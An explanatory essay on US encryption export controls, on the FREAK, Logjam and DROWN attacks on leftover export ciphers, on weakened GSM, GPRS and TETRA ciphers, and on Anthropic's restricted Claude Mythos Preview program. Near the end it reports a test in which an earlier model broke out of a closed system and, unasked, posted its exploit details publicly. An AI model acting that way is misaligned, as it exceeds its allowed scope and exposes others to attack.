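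Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a license for the same chapter in electronic form. He lost in the trial court, which thought the code's function outweighed its expressive side. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh this protection, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new export rules.

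After the Bernstein opinion was withdrawn, Junger's case became the leading one on code as speech, as he remarked in a comment carried by LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. By backing down first, the government avoided a standing appeals ruling in either case that the encryption controls were unconstitutional.

### From the 1996 report to the rules of January 2000

Congress had asked the National Research Council for advice well before the courts ruled. Critics of the controls expected little from the council's committee, because former officials dominated it and 13 of its 16 members received security clearances. Its 1996 report nevertheless concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. The committee thought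 widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and wanted an orderly transition.

The administration instead tied 56-bit exports to key recovery, and by the time it dropped that condition in 1998, customers had come to expect 128 bits. Diffie and Landau call the concession "too little, too late". In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. On September 16 Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The new rules gave industry most of what it wanted and kept the power to regulate in the executive branch.

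Under the rules of January 14, 2000, key length largely stopped mattering. What an exporter had to do now depended on the product and the customer:

| Export | Main requirement from January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Retail products, sold widely and not customized for each user | One government review, normally within 30 days, then largely free export |
| Other products | Sales to companies often allowed, sales to foreign governments more tightly controlled |
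| Open-source code | Notice to the Commerce Department on publication |
| Published code that needs a license for commercial use | Notice on publication, and approval before licensing it to a foreign customer |

Products meant to protect communications infrastructure could not count as retail. According to Diffie and Landau, this mattered because national communication systems were the main target of American interception. The government had freed the encryption that individuals and small companies used, while keeping more control over equipment that could shut the NSA out of a whole country's network. In July 2000, after the European Union had dropped its internal controls, the US government also removed the license requirement for exports to EU members and several other allies.

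### Whether the controls worked

By 1991, the export controls had failed to keep strong encryption from people who were prepared to find and install a program. PGP protected human rights workers in the Balkans and Guatemala, according to its author, Zimmermann. The export rules would not have stopped a drug ring or a foreign ministry from using it too.

Diffie and Landau argue that the controls were "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, in the United States as well as abroad. American companies depended on foreign sales, and a separate domestic edition cost money and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Security also works best when designers build it in from the start. Many companies therefore designed for export and gave everyone little or no encryption, and most people use whatever comes with their software. The Congressional Research Service's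 *Encryption Technology* likewise says the administration used export rules to influence what Americans could buy, since domestic use was unrestricted. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, and Diffie backed Bernstein in court, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the policy worked.

They also explain how the government could benefit from the controls even though a student could break a 40-bit key. The NSA gained most from unencrypted traffic. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, and if only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption makes them stand out. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the cost of sorting and breaking it all would have been a formidable obstacle.

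It is harder to say how much of this was due to the controls. Diffie and Landau, like the National Research Council, see other causes: encryption was difficult to build into communication systems, and it brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. In 2001, more than a year after the liberalization, Zimmermann wrote that PGP was still almost the only way anyone encrypted email, and PGP had been free for ten years. Habit and inconvenience clearly account for some of the effect that both critics and defenders attribute to the law.

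Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For much of that time, though, the market for encryption was almost entirely military, so there was little civilian use to prevent. The policy faced a harder test in the 1990s, when businesses and the public began to want encryption. For a few years, the controls probably made it easier for intelligence agencies to listen to people who used ordinary software. They did much less against the terrorists and drug dealers whom officials cited in public, since anyone with something to hide had a reason to install PGP.

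## FREAK, Logjam and DROWN: attacks through leftover export ciphers

The export ciphers stayed in web software long after the US government relaxed its export rules in January 2000. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found three attacks, named FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that used these ciphers against people who had never chosen a weak cipher. Software makers have long since fixed the flaws.

### Why the old ciphers were still there

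After version 3.0, Netscape's SSL protocol continued under the name TLS (Transport Layer Security), which still protects connections to web addresses that begin with https. TLS 1.0 kept the export suites and TLS 1.1 deprecated them. By 2015 the main browsers neither offered nor accepted them, but many servers still accepted them. A website that dropped an old suite risked turning away customers with old software. Keeping it seemed harmless, because a browser and a server should settle on the strongest suite that both support.

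At the start of a handshake, the browser lists the cipher suites it supports and the server picks one. These messages are unencrypted because the two sides have no key yet, so anyone who controls part of the network between them, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi hotspot, can change the list. In a downgrade attack, the attacker changes it to make the two sides use a weaker cipher than the strongest one they both support.

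SSL 3.0 and TLS have two defenses against tampering with the browser's list of cipher suites. The browser should refuse any suite it did not offer. At the end of the handshake, each side also sends a Finished message containing a kind of checksum of all the handshake messages it has sent and received. If someone changed the list along the way, the checksums don't match and the connection fails.

But each side computes its checksum with a key that the handshake has just produced. An attacker who can work out that key before the connection times out can also forge the Finished messages. This is infeasible against a strong key exchange, but by 2015 it was feasible against an export one, so the check no longer reliably kept users off weak ciphers. The attacker still had to get past the first defense, and FREAK and Logjam did so in different ways.

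### FREAK: a short key the browser had not asked for

In *A Messy State of the Union* (2017, first presented in 2015), Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues tested eight TLS libraries, the ready-made code that handles handshakes for browsers and servers. They sent each library handshakes with messages missing, repeated or in the wrong order, and noted when it carried on instead of closing the connection. Six of the eight had serious flaws.

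One of these flaws involved the temporary 512-bit keys that servers signed for export connections. The server sends such a key in an extra message that should not appear in an ordinary RSA handshake. Several libraries, including OpenSSL and the one on Apple's devices, accepted the message in ordinary handshakes and used the short key instead of the long one in the server's certificate.

An attacker in the middle could therefore request an export connection from the server and pass the server's signed short key to the browser. The signature was genuine, so the browser accepted the key and continued as if it had the strong connection it had requested. The attacker then had to factor the 512-bit key to read the traffic or impersonate the website.

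Factoring a temporary key took longer than a browser would wait, but attackers had more time because many servers reused their keys. Creating a key is slow, so these servers created one when they started and used it until they restarted, usually days later. An attacker could download the key, factor it, and impersonate the site until the server restarted. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer who worked with the team, factored the keys of prominent sites within hours on machines rented from Amazon. Internet-wide scans suggested that more than 25% of HTTPS servers still supported these export suites, a share the researchers called surprisingly high.

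The attack worked only if both the browser and the server were vulnerable. Vulnerable browsers included Safari, Chrome, Opera, Internet Explorer and the browsers on Android and BlackBerry phones, but not Firefox. The researchers reported the flaws to the library makers, who released patches so that browsers would reject the unexpected key. OpenSSL's developers later rewrote the code that tracks the order of messages, partly because of this work.

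### Logjam: one long computation for many websites

Logjam attacked the other common method of agreeing on a key, Diffie-Hellman. The two sides share a prime number *p* and a base *g*, both public. One side picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. The other does the same with its own secret, *b*. Each can then compute the remainder of *g^(ab)*, which becomes the shared secret. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both arrive at 2. To find the secret, an eavesdropper has to recover *a* or *b*. This problem, called the discrete logarithm, is trivial for a prime like 23 but very hard for a large one.

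Finding one discrete logarithm from scratch for a 512-bit prime takes more work than factoring an RSA key of the same size. But the best known method, the number field sieve, does nearly all of that work on the prime alone, before it uses the numbers a particular browser and server exchanged. An attacker can therefore do this work once for a prime and reuse the results against everyone who shares it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that mathematical cryptographers knew this well, but the people who built and ran systems apparently did not.

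In their 2015 scans, the researchers found that 92% of the popular websites that supported export Diffie-Hellman used one of two 512-bit primes for it. Of these sites, 82% used the same prime, which was built into many versions of the Apache web server.

The computation for each of the two primes took about a week:

| Stage | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | about 3 hours | 7,600 core-hours |
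| Sieving, which collects number relations | 15 hours | 21,400 core-hours |
| Solving the resulting system of equations | 120 hours | 60,000 core-hours |
| Each connection after that | about 70 seconds | one 36-core server |

The first three stages would take a single processor core about ten years. The researchers used idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 cores for the first two stages and a small cluster for the third. By 2017, newer software and hardware had cut the week's work to about two days.

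An attacker still had to get browsers to use a 512-bit prime. An export Diffie-Hellman message has the same form as an ordinary one, and the server's signature covers the prime but not the name of the cipher suite. The attacker could therefore ask the server for an export suite, tell the browser that the server had picked an ordinary one, and pass on the signed short prime. Browsers accepted it because they didn't require primes to be long enough. The library code followed the standard, so the flaw was in TLS itself.

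Seventy seconds is longer than most browsers wait, but the team found ways to keep some connections open. Some servers also reused their secret number for hours, so an attacker could compute it in advance. The attack applied to 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, about 45,000 sites, and to 3.4% of all HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates.

Major browsers responded by rejecting short primes, and Chrome dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman altogether. Adrian and colleagues advised browsers to require at least 1,024 bits, and servers to use at least 2,048 and switch off the export suites. They doubted that 1,024 bits would stop a government. They roughly estimated that special hardware costing about $13 million could do the long computation for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. At the time of their scans, an eavesdropper who had done this for the most common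 1,024-bit prime could have read connections to 18% of popular HTTPS sites without a downgrade. They thought leaked NSA documents about decrypting private networks were consistent with such a capability, though not proof of it.

### DROWN: an obsolete protocol with the same key

DROWN worked without altering any traffic to or from the user's browser. It used SSL 2.0, which Netscape published in 1995 and researchers broke almost at once. SSL 3.0 replaced it in 1996, but version 2.0 was not officially deprecated until 2011, according to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*. Administrators saw little harm in leaving it on, since modern browsers would not use it. Many also thought bad encryption was better than none, especially for email.

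*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) found that 6 million of 36 million HTTPS servers still supported SSL 2.0. Many more were at risk because organizations often use one RSA key for several services. A company's web server might run only modern TLS while its mail server, using the same key, still accepted SSL 2.0. An attacker could then use the mail server to decrypt traffic to the website.

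To meet the 40-bit export limit, SSL 2.0 split a 16-byte session key in two. The browser encrypted five bytes with the server's RSA key and sent the other 11 in the clear. The server decrypted whatever it received and replied with a message encrypted under the resulting session key, without waiting for proof that the sender knew that key. An attacker could try all 2^40 values of the five hidden bytes and, by repeating the request, learn whether the server had decrypted a correctly formatted message. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher had shown that, with enough such answers, an attacker could decrypt an RSA message without the private key.

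The team recorded about 1,000 modern TLS connections to a server, expecting to decrypt one of them. That might be enough for an attacker, since a single connection can reveal a password. The attack then required about 40,000 SSL 2.0 connections to the server and 2^50 (about a million billion) trial encryptions. It finished in under eight hours on 200 machines rented from Amazon, at a cost of $440, and in under 18 hours on 40 graphics processors worth about $18,000. This version worked only against connections that used RSA to agree on a key, but it exposed 33% of all HTTPS servers and 22% of those with trusted certificates.

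A faster version of DROWN exploited programming errors that were in OpenSSL from 1998 until March 2015. It took less than a minute on one processor, which was fast enough to interfere with a live connection. It still worked against 26% of HTTPS servers.

OpenSSL's developers had tried to get rid of SSL 2.0 in 2010 by removing its ciphers from the default list, but they left the protocol code in place. A separate bug let a client choose an SSL 2.0 cipher, including an export one, that the server had not offered, so some servers still accepted ciphers their administrators had disabled. OpenSSL fixed this bug in January 2016 and then made it impossible to configure a server that was vulnerable to DROWN. Microsoft had already disabled SSL 2.0 in the supported versions of its web server.

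### Who was exposed

The shares are not directly comparable, because the teams counted different groups of servers:

| Attack | Share exposed | Computing time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | More than 25% of HTTPS servers | Hours for each server key, on rented machines |
| Logjam | 8.4% of popular HTTPS sites | A week for each prime, then about 70 seconds for each connection |
| DROWN, general version | 33% of HTTPS servers | Under 8 hours and $440 for one connection out of about 1,000 |
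| DROWN, faster version | 26% of HTTPS servers | Under a minute on one processor |

These figures count vulnerable servers, not people whose messages were stolen. FREAK and Logjam also required control of the network between the user and the website, which a Wi-Fi operator or a government has but most criminals don't. A DROWN attacker only had to record traffic and then connect to the server.

None of the attacks depended on where the user lived. By 2015 a browser in Ohio was as vulnerable to a downgrade as one in France, although neither offered an export cipher. The weak ciphers had been meant for foreigners, but leftover support for them put Americans at risk long after the government had dropped the distinction.

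### How weak 512 bits is now

The 512-bit limit was already too weak when the export rules changed. Between January and August 1999, a large group of volunteers and researchers factored RSA-155, a 512-bit challenge number. The final stages took more than nine days on a Cray supercomputer, according to *Integer factorization records*. A project at Paderborn University, *cuda-mpqs*, has since factored the same number in about 700 hours of graphics-processor time, mostly on 64 processors.

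The public factoring record is now far beyond 512 bits. On September 19, 2026, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored an 896-bit challenge number with Anthropic's AI model Claude. This was the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The work took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). By the formula that Adrian and colleagues use for their own estimates, an 896-bit number takes roughly 250,000 times as much work as a 512-bit one, though they caution that such estimates can easily be off by a factor of ten.

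The 2026 records came from running existing methods faster on graphics processors, and this approach still cannot break 2,048-bit keys. The safety margin is smaller for 1,024-bit keys. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor these keys and forge signatures made with them using less computation, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. These results concern RSA rather than Diffie-Hellman, but they suggest that the minimum recommended after Logjam was a stopgap.

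### Export rules or bad maintenance

It is debatable whether the export rules were to blame. The government had allowed strong encryption for fifteen years, and nobody forced websites to keep the old suites. FREAK also depended on a programming error that some libraries didn't have. Beurdouche and colleagues blame the way programmers combined several kinds of handshake in one program. The TLS standard described the correct sequence of messages for each kind but left programmers to work out how to combine them. In the same tests, they found that an attacker could impersonate any website to some Java programs by skipping messages, with no export cipher involved. Their main remedy was code that a computer can prove correct.

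The case against the export rules is strongest for Logjam. Adrian and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could break every 512-bit prime could read ordinary connections to only 118 of the popular HTTPS sites, but could read connections to about 45,100 by downgrading them to an export suite. Few administrators had carelessly left their sites using such short primes by default, so nearly all of the danger came from the export suites. A better-designed signature would also have prevented the attack, but without the export suites far fewer sites would have been at risk in the first place.

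The Logjam paper draws this conclusion under the heading "Don't deliberately weaken cryptography". It argues that the additional complexity left software vulnerable for decades, even after the government relaxed the rules and developers tried to remove the weak suites. It presents both Logjam and FREAK as warnings of the "long-term debilitating effects" of deliberately weakening encryption.

DROWN fits this argument less well. SSL 2.0 had serious flaws besides its export ciphers, and Aviram and colleagues mainly concluded that designers and administrators should prioritize phasing out obsolete standards. The faster version of their attack did not need an export cipher. But it exploited the way OpenSSL handled the unencrypted part of the session key, which SSL 2.0 included to support 40-bit encryption, so a feature added for weak ciphers made the stronger ones vulnerable too.

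The weak ciphers were there because of a 1990s export rule. Bad maintenance kept them in use for so long, and programming errors created some of the ways attackers could reach them. But FREAK would have achieved little if that rule had not left servers still signing 512-bit keys. The government could end the rule with a notice in the Federal Register, but thousands of developers and administrators then had to remove its effects from their own systems. Most of them had little reason to hurry until someone published an attack.

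## Weakened ciphers in mobile phones and police radios

Browser makers did not hide the 40-bit limit, so foreign customers could look it up and install something stronger. In the same decade, European engineers designed weakened ciphers for mobile phones and two-way radios but kept the designs secret. For years, the people who relied on these ciphers could not check how strong they were. Researchers have since exposed the weaknesses of three of them: A5/2 for phone calls, GEA-1 for mobile data, and TEA1 for radios used by police forces and power companies.

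### Phone calls under A5/2

GSM was the dominant mobile phone system of its time, with more than 787 million customers by the end of 2002. It had two ciphers for the radio link between a phone and the network. Export rules limited where operators could use the stronger one, A5/1, and operators elsewhere could use the weaker one, A5/2. Both took a 64-bit key, so a buyer could not have told from the key lengths which was stronger.

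Marc Briceno reverse-engineered both designs from an actual phone in 1999. Other researchers broke A5/2 immediately, but their attack required knowing something about the content of the call. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*, by Barkan, Biham and Keller, described an attack in 2003 that didn't need this knowledge. It found the key from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call in less than a second on a personal computer, after a one-time preparation of about five and a half hours. The attack worked because GSM added error-correcting data before encrypting, which gave every message a predictable structure.

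This was bad for customers in countries that had only A5/2, but it also affected those with A5/1. A phone computed its session key from a secret it shared with the operator and a random number that the network sent. The key did not depend on the cipher, so the phone used the same one for A5/1, A5/2 and a newer cipher, A5/3. Nearly every phone also supported A5/2, so that its owner could make encrypted calls when traveling in countries that had only that cipher.

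An attacker who impersonated the network could therefore make a phone briefly use A5/2, recover the key, and use it to decrypt calls protected by the stronger cipher. This also worked on calls the attacker had recorded, possibly years earlier. DROWN later exploited the same kind of key sharing on the web. Barkan and colleagues suggested making the keys for A5/3 unrelated to those for the older ciphers.

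### GEA-1: a 64-bit key with 40 bits of security

In the early 2000s, many people first connected to the mobile internet through GPRS, a data service on GSM networks. A group of experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed a cipher for it, GEA-1, in 1998. They had to use a 64-bit key and make the cipher "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". ETSI's public report did not explain how the export requirement affected the cipher's strength, and its evaluators concluded that GEA-1 gave adequate protection against eavesdropping.

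More than twenty years later, an anonymous source gave the design to a team of academics. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021), shows that the cipher loads its key into three registers, two of which hold 64 bits between them. Those two should have nearly 2^64 possible starting states, but the way GEA-1 fills them allows only 2^40. Finding the key therefore takes about as much work as searching for a 40-bit one.

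To test whether the weakness could be an accident, the team randomly changed the internal wiring of the two registers a million times. None of the random versions came close to being as weak. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds of this happening by chance to those of getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row.

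The team also looked for a rule that would explain the 40-bit figure. A French decree of 1998 relaxed some controls for products whose keys could be found in 2^40 trials or fewer. This is a possible explanation but not a conclusive one, because the decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones, regardless of cipher strength, as long as they did not encrypt calls end to end. ETSI then removed most of the doubt about intent. According to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*, a spokesperson said that ETSI had followed "export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1". GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, came about a year later, after the rules had eased. The team broke GEA-2 too, with more difficulty, but found no sign of deliberate weakening.

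ETSI's standards have prohibited GEA-1 in phones since 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including the iPhone XR and the Samsung Galaxy S9, and all six still supported it. In a survey they cite of 100 operators, none preferred GEA-1, though 38 preferred no encryption. Phones that supported GEA-1 were still at risk, because an attacker could use it to recover the key of an earlier session encrypted with a stronger cipher, much as with A5/2.

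The practical danger today is small because most data travels over newer networks, and websites and apps add their own encryption. Few did in the early 2000s, so a passive eavesdropper could have read everything a customer sent over a network that used GEA-1. New phones had been banned from including the cipher for nearly eight years before the industry's certification scheme began testing for it in January 2021, after the researchers had reported their findings.

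### TETRA and its four ciphers

TETRA is a European radio standard from 1995, and most of the world's police forces use it. So do armies, airports, railways and utilities. Its original ciphers all take an 80-bit key, but ETSI intended them for different customers:

| Cipher | Intended users | What researchers have found since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | General use worldwide | Key reduced to 32 bits |
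| TEA2 | Emergency services in Europe | No serious weakness |
| TEA3 | Emergency services outside Europe | Odd design features, but no practical attack |
| TEA4 | General use, rarely adopted | Weakened design |

Governments also influenced who got which cipher through export licenses. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that some western European companies had asked to sell TEA3 to customers abroad but were refused and had to supply TEA1 instead.

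Only manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement could see the ciphers, so the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue bought a Motorola radio and extracted them from it. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) reported in *All cops are broadcasting* that TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting, which they called "an obviously deliberate weakening". An ordinary graphics card tried every possible key in 52 seconds. An exported Netscape browser had 256 times as many possible keys.

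An eavesdropper could do this without transmitting anything, and could decrypt recordings as well as live traffic. TEA1's main users were operators of critical infrastructure such as pipelines, railways and power grids, though some police and military agencies outside Europe also relied on it. TETRA is less common in the United States, but Techdirt's *Sensitive police first responder communications tech used flimsy encryption* (2023) repeats WIRED's finding that several electric utilities, an oil refinery, three international airports and a state border agency used it. They may not all have used TEA1.

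Zetter asked Murgatroyd whether an attacker could send false commands to open a circuit breaker or a pipeline valve. Murgatroyd answered that this was much harder than listening in, because the attacker would need a false base station and TETRA radios check that a base station is genuine. The researchers disputed this, and their paper says that the recovered key also lets an attacker encrypt forged messages.

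No software update can make TEA1 strong while keeping it compatible with existing radios. An operator could switch to another cipher, but would have to update or replace every radio in the network, with no secure way to do it gradually. Meijer and colleagues asked ETSI to let TEA1's users adopt TEA2, because its license terms excluded most of them.

### What buyers were told

Midnight Blue called the reduction a backdoor. In its reply of July 24, 2023, ETSI (2023) rejected the word, saying that export regulations had determined the strength of the encryption. It said it knew of no exploitation on working networks and advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that only the sender and receiver can remove. In Dark Reading's *TETRA owner dismiss backdoor claims in vulnerability research*, one of the researchers called the statement about exploitation fairly meaningless,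 since listening to TEA1 traffic leaves no trace.

The argument over the word "backdoor" matters less than it may seem, because the two sides agree on most of the facts. Murgatroyd told Zetter that a cipher with 80 effective bits would not have been exportable, and that his colleagues would have preferred a strong key. Crypto Museum reports that Philips Crypto, a Dutch company, developed TEA1 in 1996 and 1997 for ETSI's cipher experts, the same group that designed GEA-1. One of the developers said that the reduction was mandatory for export and clearly visible in the specification. But only some people were allowed to read it. According to Murgatroyd, even the ETSI group that ran the TETRA project did not know about the reduction until the experts delivered the cipher, and some of those experts worked for governments.

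The record of the 1990s doesn't support his other view, that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. The graphics computer that broke Netscape's 40-bit encryption in January 1996 could have tried every 32-bit key in under an hour and a half, if TEA1 keys took about as long to test. After ETSI made a similar argument in public, the researchers broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, as Crypto Museum also reports.

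When Zetter asked why ETSI had not told people about the 32 bits, Murgatroyd said the ciphers were private. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the vendors knew and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd also argued that people should have realized that three different ciphers would not be equally secure. Zetter replied that a power company hears only about the radios it is allowed to buy and may never learn that a better cipher exists, and Murgatroyd conceded the point.

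I think this is the main difference from export browsers. A company that knew its browser used 40-bit keys could keep sensitive data off the web, or buy encryption from a local firm, as German banks did. A railway that believed it had an 80-bit cipher had no reason to pay for a second layer of encryption or keep certain commands off the radio. It would have trusted the cipher, just as someone who unknowingly gets worse answers from an AI model would trust those answers.

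Secrecy may have kept ordinary criminals from learning about the weakness, but it is harder to defend if hostile states learned about it anyway. Meijer and colleagues argue that these states probably had the specification already, and one episode supports them. After extracting the ciphers, Meijer's team learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not plan to publish it. The ciphers had therefore leaked at least once while customers still knew nothing about the weakness.

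### Publication, and another reduced key

In 2022 ETSI introduced three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, which it also planned to keep secret. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended secrecy. He accepted that ETSI could decide otherwise, but when Zetter asked why it didn't, he said he didn't know.

ETSI changed its position within months. In November 2023 it announced that its TETRA committee, including users, manufacturers and governments, had agreed to publish all seven ciphers (ETSI, 2023). It explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

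Outside cryptographers could now examine the whole set. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*, by Willi Meier, Lukas Stennes and others, describes TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 as obviously weakened. TEA7 is one of the new ciphers, so ETSI had again included a weaker design, though this time buyers can find out. The paper also reports that the part of TEA3 that handles the key splits into two 40-bit halves. The researchers could not turn this into a practical attack, although it looked at first like another intentional weakness.

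Midnight Blue also examined the end-to-end encryption that ETSI had recommended to remedy TEA1. The team extracted one version from a popular radio made by the British company Sepura. In WHY2025 (2025), the program of a Dutch hacker camp, they describe an "intentionally weakened" variant that reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits, a length the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken in 1998. Midnight Blue found that an attacker could also insert speech into encrypted channels and replay old text messages.

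The follow-up also found the mistake that had exposed GSM calls in 2003. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that networks supporting several TETRA ciphers use the same network key for all of them. If one of them is TEA1, an attacker can recover the key through it and then decrypt TEA2 or TEA3 traffic. European police forces with the best cipher could be affected if their network also supported the export cipher.

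ETSI replied that the end-to-end encryption was not part of its standard. A security group at The Critical Communications Association, the TETRA industry body, had produced it, according to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, a WIRED report from August 2025. It remains unclear who uses the 56-bit variant and whether any of them know how weak it is, according to a WIRED passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) quotes in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*.

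## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected organizations only

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access to about 50 organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. It publicly disclosed that a stronger model existed and that most people could not use it, whereas most TETRA customers did not know that manufacturers were selling other buyers a better cipher. Anthropic also published a system card of more than 240 pages, describing the model's abilities and risks. This was its first system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

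### Why Anthropic held it back

The model is good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make software do something it shouldn't, and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have models with the same skills and that some might be less careful with them. It wanted the owners of the most important software to find and fix its flaws first. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company worried most about the exploits because the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

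Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) makes clear that the policy did not require the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, so it did so at its own discretion.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. They compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but defenders now depend on them. The team expects language models to favor defenders eventually too, but thinks attackers could gain in the short term if companies release such models carelessly.

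### What the model could do

By the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings, and cost less than $20,000 in total. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw, though Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

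The model's exploits were a bigger advance over earlier models. In one test, Anthropic gave its models known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked for working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on an up-to-date browser. But Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

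The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and did so in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended system. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of the preview succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later and completed a second, previously unsolved simulation.

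### Partners, price and terms

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the later price of Fable 5.2.

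Partners could use the model only for defensive security work, such as scanning their own code or testing their own systems. They agreed to share information and best practices with one another as far as they could. Anthropic used classifiers to detect misuse but not to block it, because it wanted trusted defenders to work without interruption. The program's safety therefore depended heavily on choosing the right partners.

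Anthropic also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to undo. In a test, researchers had told an earlier version to break out of a closed computer system and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

At first, partners also had to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic said partners had pushed for this, partly because they feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known, according to Quartz (2026). Critics objected that smaller organizations might not hear about flaws in software they used. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent risks. The week before, the company had begun telling partners that they could share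 findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they left time for repairs. Findings from US banks with access were also reaching community and regional banks without it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In its first progress update, on May 22, Anthropic (2026) said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

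Anthropic gave no total for how many of their flaws the partners had fixed. It gave much more detail about open-source software, where it had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and they have to check each report, write a repair and release it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the May count of reports and patches to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for November 2:

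| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include findings by other Claude models. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and nobody knows how many have.

In May Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, and much of that time remained. Some make repairs without announcing them. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By November the 90 days could no longer be the main explanation. They had run out for all 1,596 reports made by May 22, and even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover fewer than half.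 Some of the reports may have been duplicates, however. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its count of reports in November after finding many duplicates.

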